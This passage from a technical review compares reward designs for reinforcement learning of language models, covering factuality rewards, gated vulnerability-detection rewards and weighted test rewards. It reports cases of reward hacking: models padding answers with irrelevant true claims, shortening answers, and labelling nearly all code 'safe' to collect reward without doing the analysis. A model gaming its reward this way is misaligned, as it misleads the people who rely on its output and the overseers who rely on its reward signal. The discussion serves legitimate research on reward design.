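Two months earlier, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), mostly at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, had published a decomposed reward for the same problem in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They argue that a reward based only on the share of correct claims invites short answers, because one correct fact gives the same perfect precision as fifty correct facts. Rewarding the number of correct facts has a flaw too, since it lets a model pad its answer with irrelevant ones. In an early experiment, their model was asked who Leon Wildes was and replied that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct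 facts about immigration law.

Their reward therefore has three terms:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first term measures precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the second measures detail. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to capture relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

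They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often another judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
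| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline result, a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23% more supported claims, comes from the run that rewarded precision and relevance and gave detail zero weight. Some of the gain in precision came from supervised fine-tuning, before the reward was used. Fine-tuning raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then added the other 12.2 points and all of the increase in supported claims.

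The run rewarded for precision and detail is the best evidence in the table for a single verdict. Adding a small reward for detail improved both factual measures, but the answers did worse when judged by GPT-4o. On precision and detail alone, this looked like the best run of the five. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the answers padded with general statements that were true but irrelevant.

The relevance term reduces the incentive to pad but doesn't remove it. An answer with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 9/11 = 0.82 for precision. Adding twenty true statements about something else raises that to 29/31 = 0.94. This gain of 0.12 is larger than the 0.1 the answer could lose by failing on relevance. A verdict on the whole answer doesn't reward padding. If the unsupported claim contradicts the passages, both versions score 0. If the model removes that claim, both score 1, and further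 statements only add chances of error.

### Where the two teams disagree

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' warning about short answers applies directly to the binary reward, which came later. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information in their answers, and Chen, Asai and colleagues observed the same failure when their KL penalty was too weak. To prevent it, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues add another term to the reward, while Chen, Asai and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the model close to where it started.

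Chen, Asai and colleagues think a continuous score rewards changes that don't improve an answer. Their VeriScore-trained model shifted to broad statements that were hard to get wrong. They also tried three intermediate designs. One turned VeriScore into a pass/fail label with a threshold of 0.5, another counted the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the third asked the binary reward's verifier for a rating from 0 to 10. All three harmed general quality more than the binary reward did. The first result counts against the simplest argument for a single verdict, because a thresholded score is also a single label. Having only two possible rewards was evidently not enough. The verifier also had to judge the answer as a whole and require it to be free of contradictions.

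As they describe it, though, their VeriScore reward was the share of supported claims, with no term for relevance. The Meta team had already shown that rewarding precision alone lowers the win rate and that adding a relevance term restores it. The binary reward therefore beat a continuous score with a known flaw, and we don't know whether it would beat the corrected version.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with both teams' methods as baselines for their own method. In their main results, which cover four models, each reward scored higher on two. The largest difference in average score was 0.7 points out of 100. On Qwen3-8B, the model behind the binary reward's best results, both rewards left the score within half a point of the untrained model's. Their score combines precision with the number of correct claims, so it penalizes very short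 answers but does not penalize irrelevant ones. It could therefore easily miss the damage that AlpacaEval detected.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the Meta result in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* Precision rose by only one to three points, and the number of supported claims fell. They used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small add-on to the model, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. More usefully, they found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, as the calculation above would predict. For every method that still produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims, so training on this reward may not have caused them.

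### The price of strictness

If each claim in a report is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a report with n claims is entirely right with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Claims in the report | Reports with no error | Groups of eight in which every report fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | under 1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% |

A model that gets nine out of ten claims right is doing fairly well, but under a strict verdict almost all of its fifty-claim reports would fail, so they would provide almost no training signal. To pass half the time on reports with twenty claims, it would need to get each claim right about 96.6% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, since one misreading can spoil several claims, so actual pass rates will usually be somewhat higher.

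Pass rates can also be far lower. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared a pass/fail rubric reward with versions that gave partial credit. Only 21 of 6,000 answers earned any reward under pass/fail, compared with 62.2% under partial credit. Answers that scored 0.92 on the rubric got zero, as the worst ones did. The answers were in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups had no passing answer and gave the model no training signal.

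The binary retrieval-augmented reward avoids this problem because it only requires that eight retrieved passages contain nothing that contradicts the response. A verifier that required support for every claim would have failed practically every biography before training, when only 8.8 of the 30 claims in an average one were correct. Even after training, an average biography had five claims that the evaluation counted as wrong, because the evaluation did require evidence for each claim. Many false claims must have passed the reward because no passage mentioned them.

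A strict verdict also encourages shorter reports. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, cutting a report from twenty claims to ten raises its chance of passing from 12% to 35%. Even a claim that is 99% certain lowers the chance slightly, so a model optimizing only for the verdict would leave it out. Rewarding average precision creates much less of this pressure, because dropping one of several equally likely claims doesn't change the expected precision.

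If the verdict also requires completeness, a report that omits a listed finding fails, so the model is no longer rewarded for leaving findings out. But it then has to get every item in the answer key right, and with twenty items its chance of passing stays at 12%.

### From factual questions to technical analysis

Factual question answering usually has no list of everything a good answer should contain, so omissions are hard to penalize and true but irrelevant statements are hard to exclude. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) works around this by building a rubric of the information each answer should cover. Script analysis starts with such a list, the answer key. An exact-match verifier gives no credit for a correct fact about malware in general, and Kim and colleagues' reward would count an unlisted address as false. Much of the evidence against continuous factuality scores therefore concerns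 problems that an answer key already prevents. That evidence applies better to the parts of a report that an LLM judge has to read, such as an explanation of a root cause, where a vague statement can be true of almost any program.

The binary reward's success carries over less well to technical analysis. Models trained with it learned to leave out things they didn't know, while the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved the correct claims they could already make. In technical analysis, the larger problem is often that the agent hasn't found the answer. The three strongest models on Kim and colleagues' benchmark missed more than half of the indicators that required following a script's logic. If the reward treats "unknown" as a full success, an agent has no reason to work through the loop, and the KL penalty doesn't give it one. The contradiction check would also need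 to change, since no web page is likely to state that a particular script does *not* contact `198.51.100.7`.

The same arithmetic applies here, and it supports a single verdict for short reports by capable agents. With five sub-findings and 90% accuracy on each, 59% of reports are complete, and all eight reports in a group get the same verdict less than 2% of the time, so partial credit adds little. It adds far more for an agent like the one in the earlier example, which finds each indicator only half the time.

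## The case for credit that depends on a correct core finding

The parts of a report often depend on each other, though the calculations so far have treated them as independent. An explanation of how an attacker would exploit a bug is worth little if the bug doesn't exist, however well it reads. A sum of separate scores might still give that report some credit for its reasoning. A single verdict would give it none, but it would also give none to a report that named the right bug and pointed to the wrong line. An intermediate view is that parts should earn credit only when the finding they rest on is right. This condition is called a gate.

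### Which findings depend on which

Suppose an agent is analyzing a malicious script that contains an encrypted block. It must recover the key, decrypt the block and find a web address in the resulting text. The wrong key produces gibberish, so an agent that reports the wrong key but the right text guessed the text, copied it from somewhere or got it by another method. Giving credit for the text only when the key is correct therefore withholds little credit for actual decryption and stops rewarding guesses.

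By contrast, an agent that misses one of two unrelated addresses in plain text can still find the other, and a defender can still block the one it found. The agent in the earlier example finds each of four indicators half the time. If the reward stopped counting at the first missing indicator on the list, the agent's average credit would fall from 2 indicators to 0.94. Half of its reports would earn nothing for their indicators, including some with three of the four correct, and the arbitrary order of the list would determine which ones.

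Sometimes a detail is useful only if the core finding is correct, even though the agent found the detail separately. A report might call a script benign and then list four real malicious addresses. Under Kim and colleagues' reward for script analysis, that report would lose only 1 of 11.5 points, for the wrong verdict. That seems fair if a program collects the addresses and blocks them, but too generous if a person reads "benign" and stops there. Making the other credit depend on a correct verdict would fix the second case, but it wouldn't change the scores of reports A to D, which all have the right verdict.

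An explanation of a software vulnerability depends on the core finding in two ways. The agent has to find the flaw before it can explain it, and nobody can use an explanation of the wrong flaw.

### Four rewards for the same task

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues compared four rewards for training a model to detect vulnerabilities. The model reads a function written in C or C++, along with the definitions it relies on, and lists any vulnerabilities. The samples come in pairs, a vulnerable function and the version developers released to fix it. They used 15,594 samples for training and 1,970 for testing.

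Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, was first trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 analyses that had passed a correctness check, and then trained with GRPO. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the judge for rewards that needed one.

| Reward | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the model labels the code correctly as vulnerable or not | +1 or −1 |
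| Type | Whether the predicted type matches the official one | +1 or −1 |
| Root cause | Whether the explanation agrees with the official description and the fix, according to the judge | +1 or −1 |
| Specification | Type, location and reasoning, against a checklist written for that sample | Weighted sum |

The types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that arranges kinds of vulnerability in a hierarchy. An answer also earned the type reward if it named a direct parent or child of the official entry.

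The type reward failed worst. Performance dropped sharply during training because the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Half the samples are fixed versions, so a model can be right half the time by always answering "safe", without any analysis, while naming the correct type for the other half is much harder. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking.

The detection reward also left the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Here the problem was that it rewarded correct labels even when the explanations were wrong. Li and colleagues examined 400 answers from Qwen3-4B, 138 of which correctly called the code vulnerable. Their percentages imply that only about 15 of these identified the root cause, but a detection reward would have given all 138 the same +1.

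With the root-cause reward, training was stable and the model improved. The specification reward made training even more efficient. Li and colleagues plot the four runs but don't state final scores, so the closest figures come from their comparison of complete methods. That comparison includes MARCO, an earlier method that uses GRPO with a reward based mainly on whether the model correctly labels the code as vulnerable or not. The last two columns below are derived from the published breakdown of how each model answered the pairs.

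| Model | Both versions right | Vulnerability found | Fixed vulnerability still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 7.5% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
| After imitation | 15.0% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| MARCO | 11.5% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| OpenVul (specification reward) | 21.1% | 26.0% | 10.0% |

MARCO found fewer vulnerabilities than the model trained only by imitation, and it also raised fewer false alarms about fixed ones. A drift towards answering "safe" would produce that pattern, although MARCO may differ from the other runs in more than its reward. OpenVul, the team's own model, found about 50% more vulnerabilities than the imitation model, but it also raised almost twice as many false alarms about fixed ones, an increase that the headline score only partly reflects.

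This is weaker support for partial credit than it looks, because the root-cause reward is itself pass/fail, giving +1 or −1 for the whole report. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing a better core finding to judge, and a supporter of the single verdict could cite it as evidence. Only the comparison between the root-cause and specification rewards tests whether crediting details helps. In a separate experiment on how to order training samples, the best run scored 18.9%. If that run used the root-cause reward, which Li and colleagues name as their default, the specification reward added about two percentage points.

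### How the specification works

Before training, a language model reads the official description of each vulnerability, the developers' message about the fix and the changed code. It then writes a checklist with three items: the type of vulnerability, the piece of code responsible, and the condition that triggers the problem. For a fixed version, the checklist requires that the report not claim the old vulnerability, cite the code that now prevents it, and explain why that code works. The reward is

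reward = 0.4 × type + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

The type score is +1 or −1, and the location and reasoning scores are each 0, 0.5 or 1. Li and colleagues chose these weights after seeing that many reports named the right type but missed the relevant code, while others found the code but misunderstood the cause.

CVE-2024-46769, a vulnerability in their data, shows how the scores combine. A device driver requests memory for a name and uses the result without checking whether the request succeeded. If the request fails, the driver follows a null pointer (an address that leads nowhere) and can crash. The second column of this table applies the formula as Li and colleagues print it, and the third leaves out the location and reasoning scores whenever the type is wrong.

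| Possible report | Printed formula | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right type, exact code, full explanation | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right type, roughly the right code, vague explanation | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Right type, nothing else right | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong type, exact code, full explanation | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| "No vulnerability" | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Li and colleagues call the type a correctness gate and say the other two scores distinguish between reports that get the type right. The printed formula doesn't enforce the gate, as the fourth row shows, though the training code may.

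The specifications require someone to design the rubric and a language model to write a checklist for each sample, or more than 15,000 for the training set. Li and colleagues call the inference cost significant but don't give a figure. They also leave open how sensitive training is to the checklist's design. For these reasons they kept the simpler root-cause reward as their default, although they credit OpenVul's results to the specifications.

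### A gate that the formula enforces

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights with an explicit gate. Its four authors include all three from *From SFT to RL*. If the core finding is wrong, it scores −1 with a weight of 0.4, and location and reasoning don't count toward the reward. A report in the wrong format loses a further 0.2.

*VULPO* has a judge decide whether the core finding is right by comparing the report with the vulnerability's description and fix, rather than by checking the CWE label. The paper's analysis of 5,527 reports in which DeepSeek-R1 correctly called code vulnerable supports this choice. The CWE type was right in 1,907 of those reports and wrong in the other 3,620. Requiring the right type would have accepted about 273 reports that explained the wrong cause and rejected about 272 that explained the right one.

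The researchers also removed parts of the reward to see which ones mattered. Training on the core finding alone gave the worst performance and was unstable. Adding the location score helped somewhat, and adding the reasoning score helped most. This is direct evidence for crediting details once the core is right. It doesn't show that the gate helps, because neither paper includes a model trained on the same three scores without the gate.

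The gate was also not enough to stop the model from favouring "safe". A "safe" answer still passes on every fixed version, so *VULPO* multiplies the advantages on vulnerable samples by a weight above 1. A second weight increases the advantages on samples that most rollouts get wrong. Without either weight, the model got both versions right 19.9% of the time. The first weight alone raised this to 20.6%, the second alone to 20.1%, and the two together to 22.6%. Performance fell again when the weight on vulnerable samples was too large.

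The gate also lets some false claims go unpenalized. For vulnerable code, the judge is told to look for the target vulnerability and ignore any others in the report, so a report that lists five types, including the target, passes as easily as one that lists only the target. The paired samples limit this, because listing the target type on the fixed version fails the gate, but unrelated false claims still carry no penalty. The researchers were lenient because their data shows only whether one particular vulnerability is present, so an extra finding might be real.

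### Credit for an unbroken run

A chain of dependent findings can have a gate at every link. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems*, apply this idea to competition mathematics. The procedure is as follows:

1. Before training, DeepSeek-V3.2 reads the reference solution to a hard problem and writes four questions of increasing difficulty. Each builds on the one before, and the last is the original problem.
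2. The model being trained sees all four questions and answers them in order in one rollout.
3. A program checks each answer and records 1 or 0.
4. The reward counts only the unbroken run of correct answers from the start, so (1,1,0,1) becomes (1,1,0,0).

This is prefix credit, which Jiang and colleagues introduced because scoring each answer separately could reward later answers after the earlier steps had failed. They regard that as a possible shortcut for reward hacking. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each question and applies it to the tokens of its answer.

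They tested the rule on Qwen3-4B-Base, which they trained on 1,024 hard problems. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on the original problem | 40.3 |
| Four questions, each correct answer earns credit | 41.9 |
| Four questions, only the last answer earns credit | 43.9 |
| Four questions, prefix credit | 44.2 |

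Crediting every correct answer did worse than giving the intermediate answers no credit. This is a reason for caution in crediting dependent sub-findings, and it supports the claim that their order matters. It is less clear that the intermediate answers needed credit. Prefix credit beat a reward for the last answer alone by only 0.3 points, and it scored lower on AMC, one of the five benchmarks (52.4 against 54.8). Most of the gain over ordinary GRPO appeared once the model was given the easier questions alongside the hard one.

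Longer chains did better in a related test. The average was 41.8 with two questions, 42.8 with three, and 44.2 with four. Jiang and colleagues found that with more questions, fewer rollouts failed to make any progress, presumably because a longer chain starts with an easier question.

### Correct findings by another route

Prefix credit assumes that the steps in the answer key are the only sensible path. Jiang and colleagues' questions don't quite meet that assumption. Each one has to make sense by itself, so a model can answer the third without having solved the second. Because the last question is the original problem, a rollout with the results (1,0,1,1) solves the problem but gets no credit for it. The training partly makes up for this, because half of the rollouts for each problem are given only the original question and scored only on the final answer.

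A badly written question causes similar trouble. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous question in the middle can block credit for everything after it. One of their published examples, about a ball bouncing inside a triangle, has the opposite flaw because its second question contains the formula that the first asks for. The model can see both questions, so it could copy the first answer instead of working it out, which makes an unbroken run of correct answers weaker evidence of its reasoning.

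Security work often offers several ways to reach the same finding. An agent might run the encrypted script in an isolated environment and watch which address it contacts, without recovering the key. The address is just as useful to a defender, but it would earn nothing if credit depended on recovering the key. The designer has to decide whether the key matters in its own right or only as a way to reach the address. If it matters only as a way to reach the address, that requirement denies credit to a method the designer hadn't thought of.

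Wu and colleagues' reward for log investigations avoids this penalty because it counts intermediate results only when the final answer is wrong. However, it also rewards lucky guesses, which a requirement that the earlier steps be correct would often catch.

### When no rollout passes the gate

A gate can also bring back groups in which every rollout fails. If each rollout has a 5% chance of passing, all eight rollouts in a group fail 66% of the time. At 20% this happens 17% of the time, and at 50% it almost never does. Under *VULPO*'s reward, the failed reports would all score −0.4, apart from any format penalty, even if one quoted the exact code and explained the problem correctly but gave it the wrong name. The extra weight for difficult samples can't help, because it multiplies an advantage of zero.

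This probably happened often in these experiments. After learning by imitation, Qwen3-4B failed all eight attempts on 65% of the test pairs. An attempt counts as failed if the model is wrong on either version, so the figure overstates how often it fails on a single sample. But in about 80% of attempts the model didn't report the target vulnerability in either version, so most of the failures were on the vulnerable code. *From SFT to RL* also describes the training samples as heavily skewed towards the hardest cases.

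If all eight reports pass the gate, their scores can still range from 0.4 to 1.0 depending on their location and reasoning, so the group provides a signal. A gate therefore suits a model that usually identifies the flaw and needs to explain it better, but does little for one that hardly ever identifies the flaw and most needs partial credit.

The printed formula in *From SFT to RL* suggests a compromise, whether or not its authors intended one. Details earn credit even when the core finding, the type, is wrong, so failed reports no longer all tie, but that credit can't make up for the wrong type. Location and reasoning add at most 0.6, while getting the type right rather than wrong adds 0.8. The best report with the wrong type therefore scores 0.2, and the worst with the right type scores 0.4.

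The compromise causes a problem in GRPO. Suppose all eight reports name the wrong type and one of them quotes the right code. Seven score −0.4 and one scores −0.2. After dividing by the standard deviation, the higher-scoring report gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get under a pass/fail reward if it were the only correct report in the group. The update would reinforce everything in that report, including the wrong type. *VULPO* skips the division, so the advantage would be only 0.175 before any weighting. That seems more reasonable for a report that quotes the right code but names the wrong type. However, neither paper tests a softer gate against a strict one.

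## Does partial credit teach the whole task or only its easier parts?

A sum of separate scores gives some reward to an unfinished report, and so does a gate once the core finding is right. Supporters of partial credit expect a model to learn the easy findings first and the hard ones later, while critics expect it to stop after the easy ones. Experiments have produced both results, even with the same model and the same pair of rewards.

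### Extra reward that leaves the goal in place

Researchers faced this problem long before language models. Suppose a program is learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. It rarely gets there by chance, so the designer adds a small reward for staying balanced. If those small rewards add up to more than the goal is worth, the best strategy may be to ride in circles. Adding rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping.

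Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the trap. They treat a task as a series of states, where each action takes the agent from a state s to a next state s′. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which can express how close that state is to the goal. Each move then earns

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

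where γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Take γ = 1 for simplicity. Riding in a circle returns the agent to its starting state, so the gains and payments cancel. Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting one. If every attempt ends at a potential of zero, that total is the same whatever the agent did, and the best policy (the best rule for choosing actions) is the same as before. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

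Partial credit on a final report is usually not potential-based shaping. Suppose a script contains one address in plain text and another that it builds in a loop, and the report should include both. Under potential-based shaping, the agent could earn 0.5 for finding the plain-text address, but it would lose that 0.5 when the attempt ended and the potential returned to zero. An incomplete report would therefore finish with 0, as it does under pass/fail. Under ordinary partial credit, the agent keeps the 0.5.

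The difference is even clearer when GRPO uses one score per report. The whole report is then a single step from the task to the end, so potential-based shaping would add the same constant to every rollout, and subtracting the group's mean would remove it. Potential-based shaping's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a reward that scores two incomplete reports differently.

This doesn't mean that partial credit always changes the best policy. If the agent can reliably find both addresses, the complete report scores highest under either reward. The rewards can disagree when the agent has to choose, for example because it has a limited number of turns:

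| Strategy | Outcome | Average partial credit | Average pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the plain-text address | Always finds that address and never the other | 0.5 | 0 |
| Start with the loop | Finds both 40% of the time, otherwise runs out of turns with neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Partial credit favours a strategy that reliably finds one of two addresses over one that finds both or neither, until the second strategy works more than half the time. A defender may want this, since one real address is better than a 40% chance of two. If only a complete report is useful, partial credit is the wrong choice.

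Ng and colleagues' result is about which policy is best, not whether training will reach that policy or how long that will take.

### How a half-right answer can stall training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies the course of training in a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one question. Each answer has a score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more probable. If the answers are unrelated, training changes each logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). The logit of a common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore rise faster than that of a rare answer that is much better.

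One of their simulations starts like this. The last column follows from the other three.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +1.0 | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.40 |
| Each of three bad answers | 0.15 | −1 | −1.0 | −0.15 |

Training pushes the mediocre answer up eight times as hard as the best one. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the probability of the best answer falls at first, even though its logit is rising. Eventually the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the mediocre answer has almost no advantage, and the best answer is too rare to have much effect, so learning nearly stops.

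If the mediocre answer instead gets −1, the same as the bad ones, the average reward starts at −0.9. The best answer is then the only one with a positive advantage, and its probability rises from the beginning. Shang and colleagues call this a beneficial error because the incorrect reward for the mediocre answer makes the model learn faster.

They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof is less informative about the typical delay. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, the time to reach it grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with credit for the mediocre answer, and at most as fast as p^(−1) without it. Because those exponents are close, making the best answer a hundred times rarer increases the ratio between the two bounds by a factor of only about 1.4, though the real gap could be larger than that ratio.

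In the theory, the reward that stalls training produces more varied scores at the start than the one that doesn't. Those extra differences led the algorithm to the wrong answer, even though the usual argument for partial credit is that it gives the algorithm more differences to learn from.

The stall also depends on the answers being unrelated. If the mediocre and best answers have a lot in common, raising the probability of one raises the other's, and the model may need credit for the mediocre answer to reach the best one. If it lowers the other's instead, the model may never reach the best answer. A report with three of the four correct addresses shares most of its content with the complete report, which should make a stall less likely.

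### One constraint or both

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on real language models with a two-part task. They added the same two formatting constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary requests, then trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO under two rewards. One gave 0.5 for each constraint the response met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier constraint from partial credit but both from the full-correctness reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. The uneven pair appears to have required the response to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which used other pairs of constraints, gave similar results.

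With the full-correctness reward, however, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs in the main setting, and neither in the other half. Even runs with the same random seed could turn out differently, because GPU calculations aren't perfectly repeatable. If partial credit reliably teaches one constraint, the model learns about one constraint per run on average under either reward. A designer who needs both constraints and can do several runs should prefer the full-correctness reward, but one who can do only a single run might not.

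An appendix reports counterexamples from two other pairs of constraints. In both, the model again started out much better at one constraint, but partial credit quickly taught it both. The full-correctness reward also taught both in one case but failed in the other. Shang and colleagues say such failures often occur when the model almost never meets both constraints at the start.

In this group too, starting with a verb looked like the easier of two paired constraints. The other was to count from 10 to 50 and print only the multiples of 7. The harder constraint may explain the difference, because a model can add the list 14, 21, 28, 35, 42, 49 to almost any response but has to rewrite the whole response to put its words in alphabetical order.

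Whether each reward works therefore depends on a different condition:

- A full-correctness reward needs complete answers to turn up often enough in the early rollouts for training to reinforce them.
- Partial credit needs the model to keep producing the hard part while it is learning the easy one. The risk is greatest when partly correct answers are much more common than complete ones and the two parts get in each other's way.

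The starting success rates show whether the condition for full correctness holds, but they are only weak evidence about the other condition. Once every rollout meets the easy constraint, the scores are 0.5 and 1 under partial credit and 0 and 1 under full correctness. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are identical. Any harm from partial credit must therefore come while the model is still settling on a way to meet the easy constraint.

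The conditions of this experiment were also unusually favorable to the full-correctness reward. Each training step used 16 requests with 96 responses each, for a total of 1,536, so even a one-in-a-thousand success would occur once or twice per step on average. Every request had the same two constraints, so a success on one request could help with all the others. By contrast, an agent analyzing scripts might get only eight attempts at each, and every script can hide its address differently.

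A designer can change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the starting model almost never produced a complete answer. In that work, training with partial credit first and then switching to full correctness gave better results than rewarding only full correctness from the start.

### When easy checks outnumber hard ones

With two constraints, half of the reward is for the hard one, but in programming the hard checks may be a small part of the total. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition problems with an average of 104 hidden tests each, which run a program on different inputs. Most tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training. For 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, its programs passed more than nine tenths of the tests over 80% of the time.

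If the reward is the share of tests passed, the easy tests dominate because there are so many of them. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias. A smaller case shows how it works. Suppose a task has eight easy checks and two hard ones, and the model makes ten attempts. Nine attempts pass each easy check, and two pass each hard one. The average score is then (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.76. Compare two of the attempts:

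| Attempt | Easy checks passed | Hard checks passed | Share passed | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.04 |
| Y | 5 | 2 | 0.70 | −0.06 |

Training would reinforce X and discourage Y, although Y is one of the few attempts to solve anything hard. A pass/fail reward would give both 0.

The bias toward easier parts comes from checks that are easy but not quite mastered, because small slips on many of them can outweigh success on a hard one. Checks that every attempt passes don't add to the bias, since they raise every score by the same amount and the algorithm subtracts the average.

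Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, recalculates the weight of each test from the current group of attempts:

w_j = exp(−αρ_j) / (N_j + δ)

Here ρ_j is the share of attempts that pass test j. The numerator gives more weight to tests that few attempts pass, and α, set to 2, controls how much more. N_j is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, so a large cluster of easy tests has to split its weight. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. To calculate N_j, VeRPO adds up a contribution from every test k in the problem:

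N_j = Σ_k exp(−(ρ_j − ρ_k)² / 2σ²)

A test with the same pass rate contributes 1, and one with a very different pass rate contributes almost nothing. The width σ determines what counts as similar, and in the worked examples it is half the standard deviation of the pass rates.

In the ten-check case, N is 8 for each easy check and 2 for each hard one. An easy check gets a weight of about 0.02 and a hard one about 0.34. X now scores 0.17 and Y scores 0.77, against an average of 0.28, so the update reinforces Y and discourages X.

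With so few checks, the numerator alone would have put Y ahead, but the denominator matters in longer lists. Wang and colleagues give an example with 100 easy tests and 10 hard ones. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while another passes 50 easy and 5 hard. Weighting by difficulty alone still scores the first program higher, by about 13.5 to 10.9, but the full formula scores the second higher, by about 0.41 to 0.14.

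VeRPO also keeps a pass/fail reward for the complete program and adds the advantage from that reward to the advantage from partial credit.

### Gains over pass/fail and over a plain pass rate

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write programs in two settings, one with a single try and one with up to four tries and test results after each. Averaged across six benchmark scores, VeRPO beat GRPO with a pass/fail reward by 1.3 points in the single-try setting and 3.1 points in the multi-try setting. The largest gain was 8.8 points, on Codeforces competition problems. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 3.5 points on average.

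They also tested parts of the reward separately in the setting with several tries. The averages below are of the five benchmark scores they published for that comparison.

| Reward | Codeforces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, ordinary GRPO | 31.6 | 51.5 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.4 | 50.7 |
| Reweighted tests | 37.6 | 53.7 |
| Pass/fail, with VeRPO's other settings | 34.7 | 52.5 |
| Reweighted tests plus pass/fail (full VeRPO) | 40.4 | 55.0 |

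Rewarding the plain share of tests passed did slightly worse overall than pass/fail, though it scored higher on two of the five benchmarks. It left fewer groups without a training signal, so a shortage of signal can't explain its lower overall score. Compared with the plain share, reweighting the tests raised the Codeforces score by 8.2 points and the average by 2.9.

Some of the 8.8-point gain came from other changes. VeRPO also multiplies the pass/fail reward by 0.95 for each try the model uses, and it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation. With those two changes and only the pass/fail reward, the model scored 34.7 on Codeforces, so partial credit accounts for at most 5.8 of the 8.8 points.

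Wang and colleagues also combined pass/fail with two simpler kinds of partial credit: the share of tests passed, and that share weighted only by difficulty. The first averaged 53.1 and the second 52.0, compared with 52.5 for pass/fail alone. Simple partial credit therefore added little to the pass/fail reward in this experiment. The table gives one score per reward, so differences of about a point may be noise.

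These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who saw gains on terminal tasks when they rewarded a plain count of passed assertions. The number of checks could explain some of the difference. Their median task had 4 assertions, which leaves little room for easy ones to outweigh hard ones. They also didn't do a matched run with pass/fail reward for comparison.

### The verdict and the hidden address

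In the invented script from earlier, the hard sub-finding is `example.net/config`, an address the script builds in a loop. Suppose an agent always gets the verdict right, finds each of the three plain-text indicators 90% of the time, and recovers that address 10% of the time, all independently.

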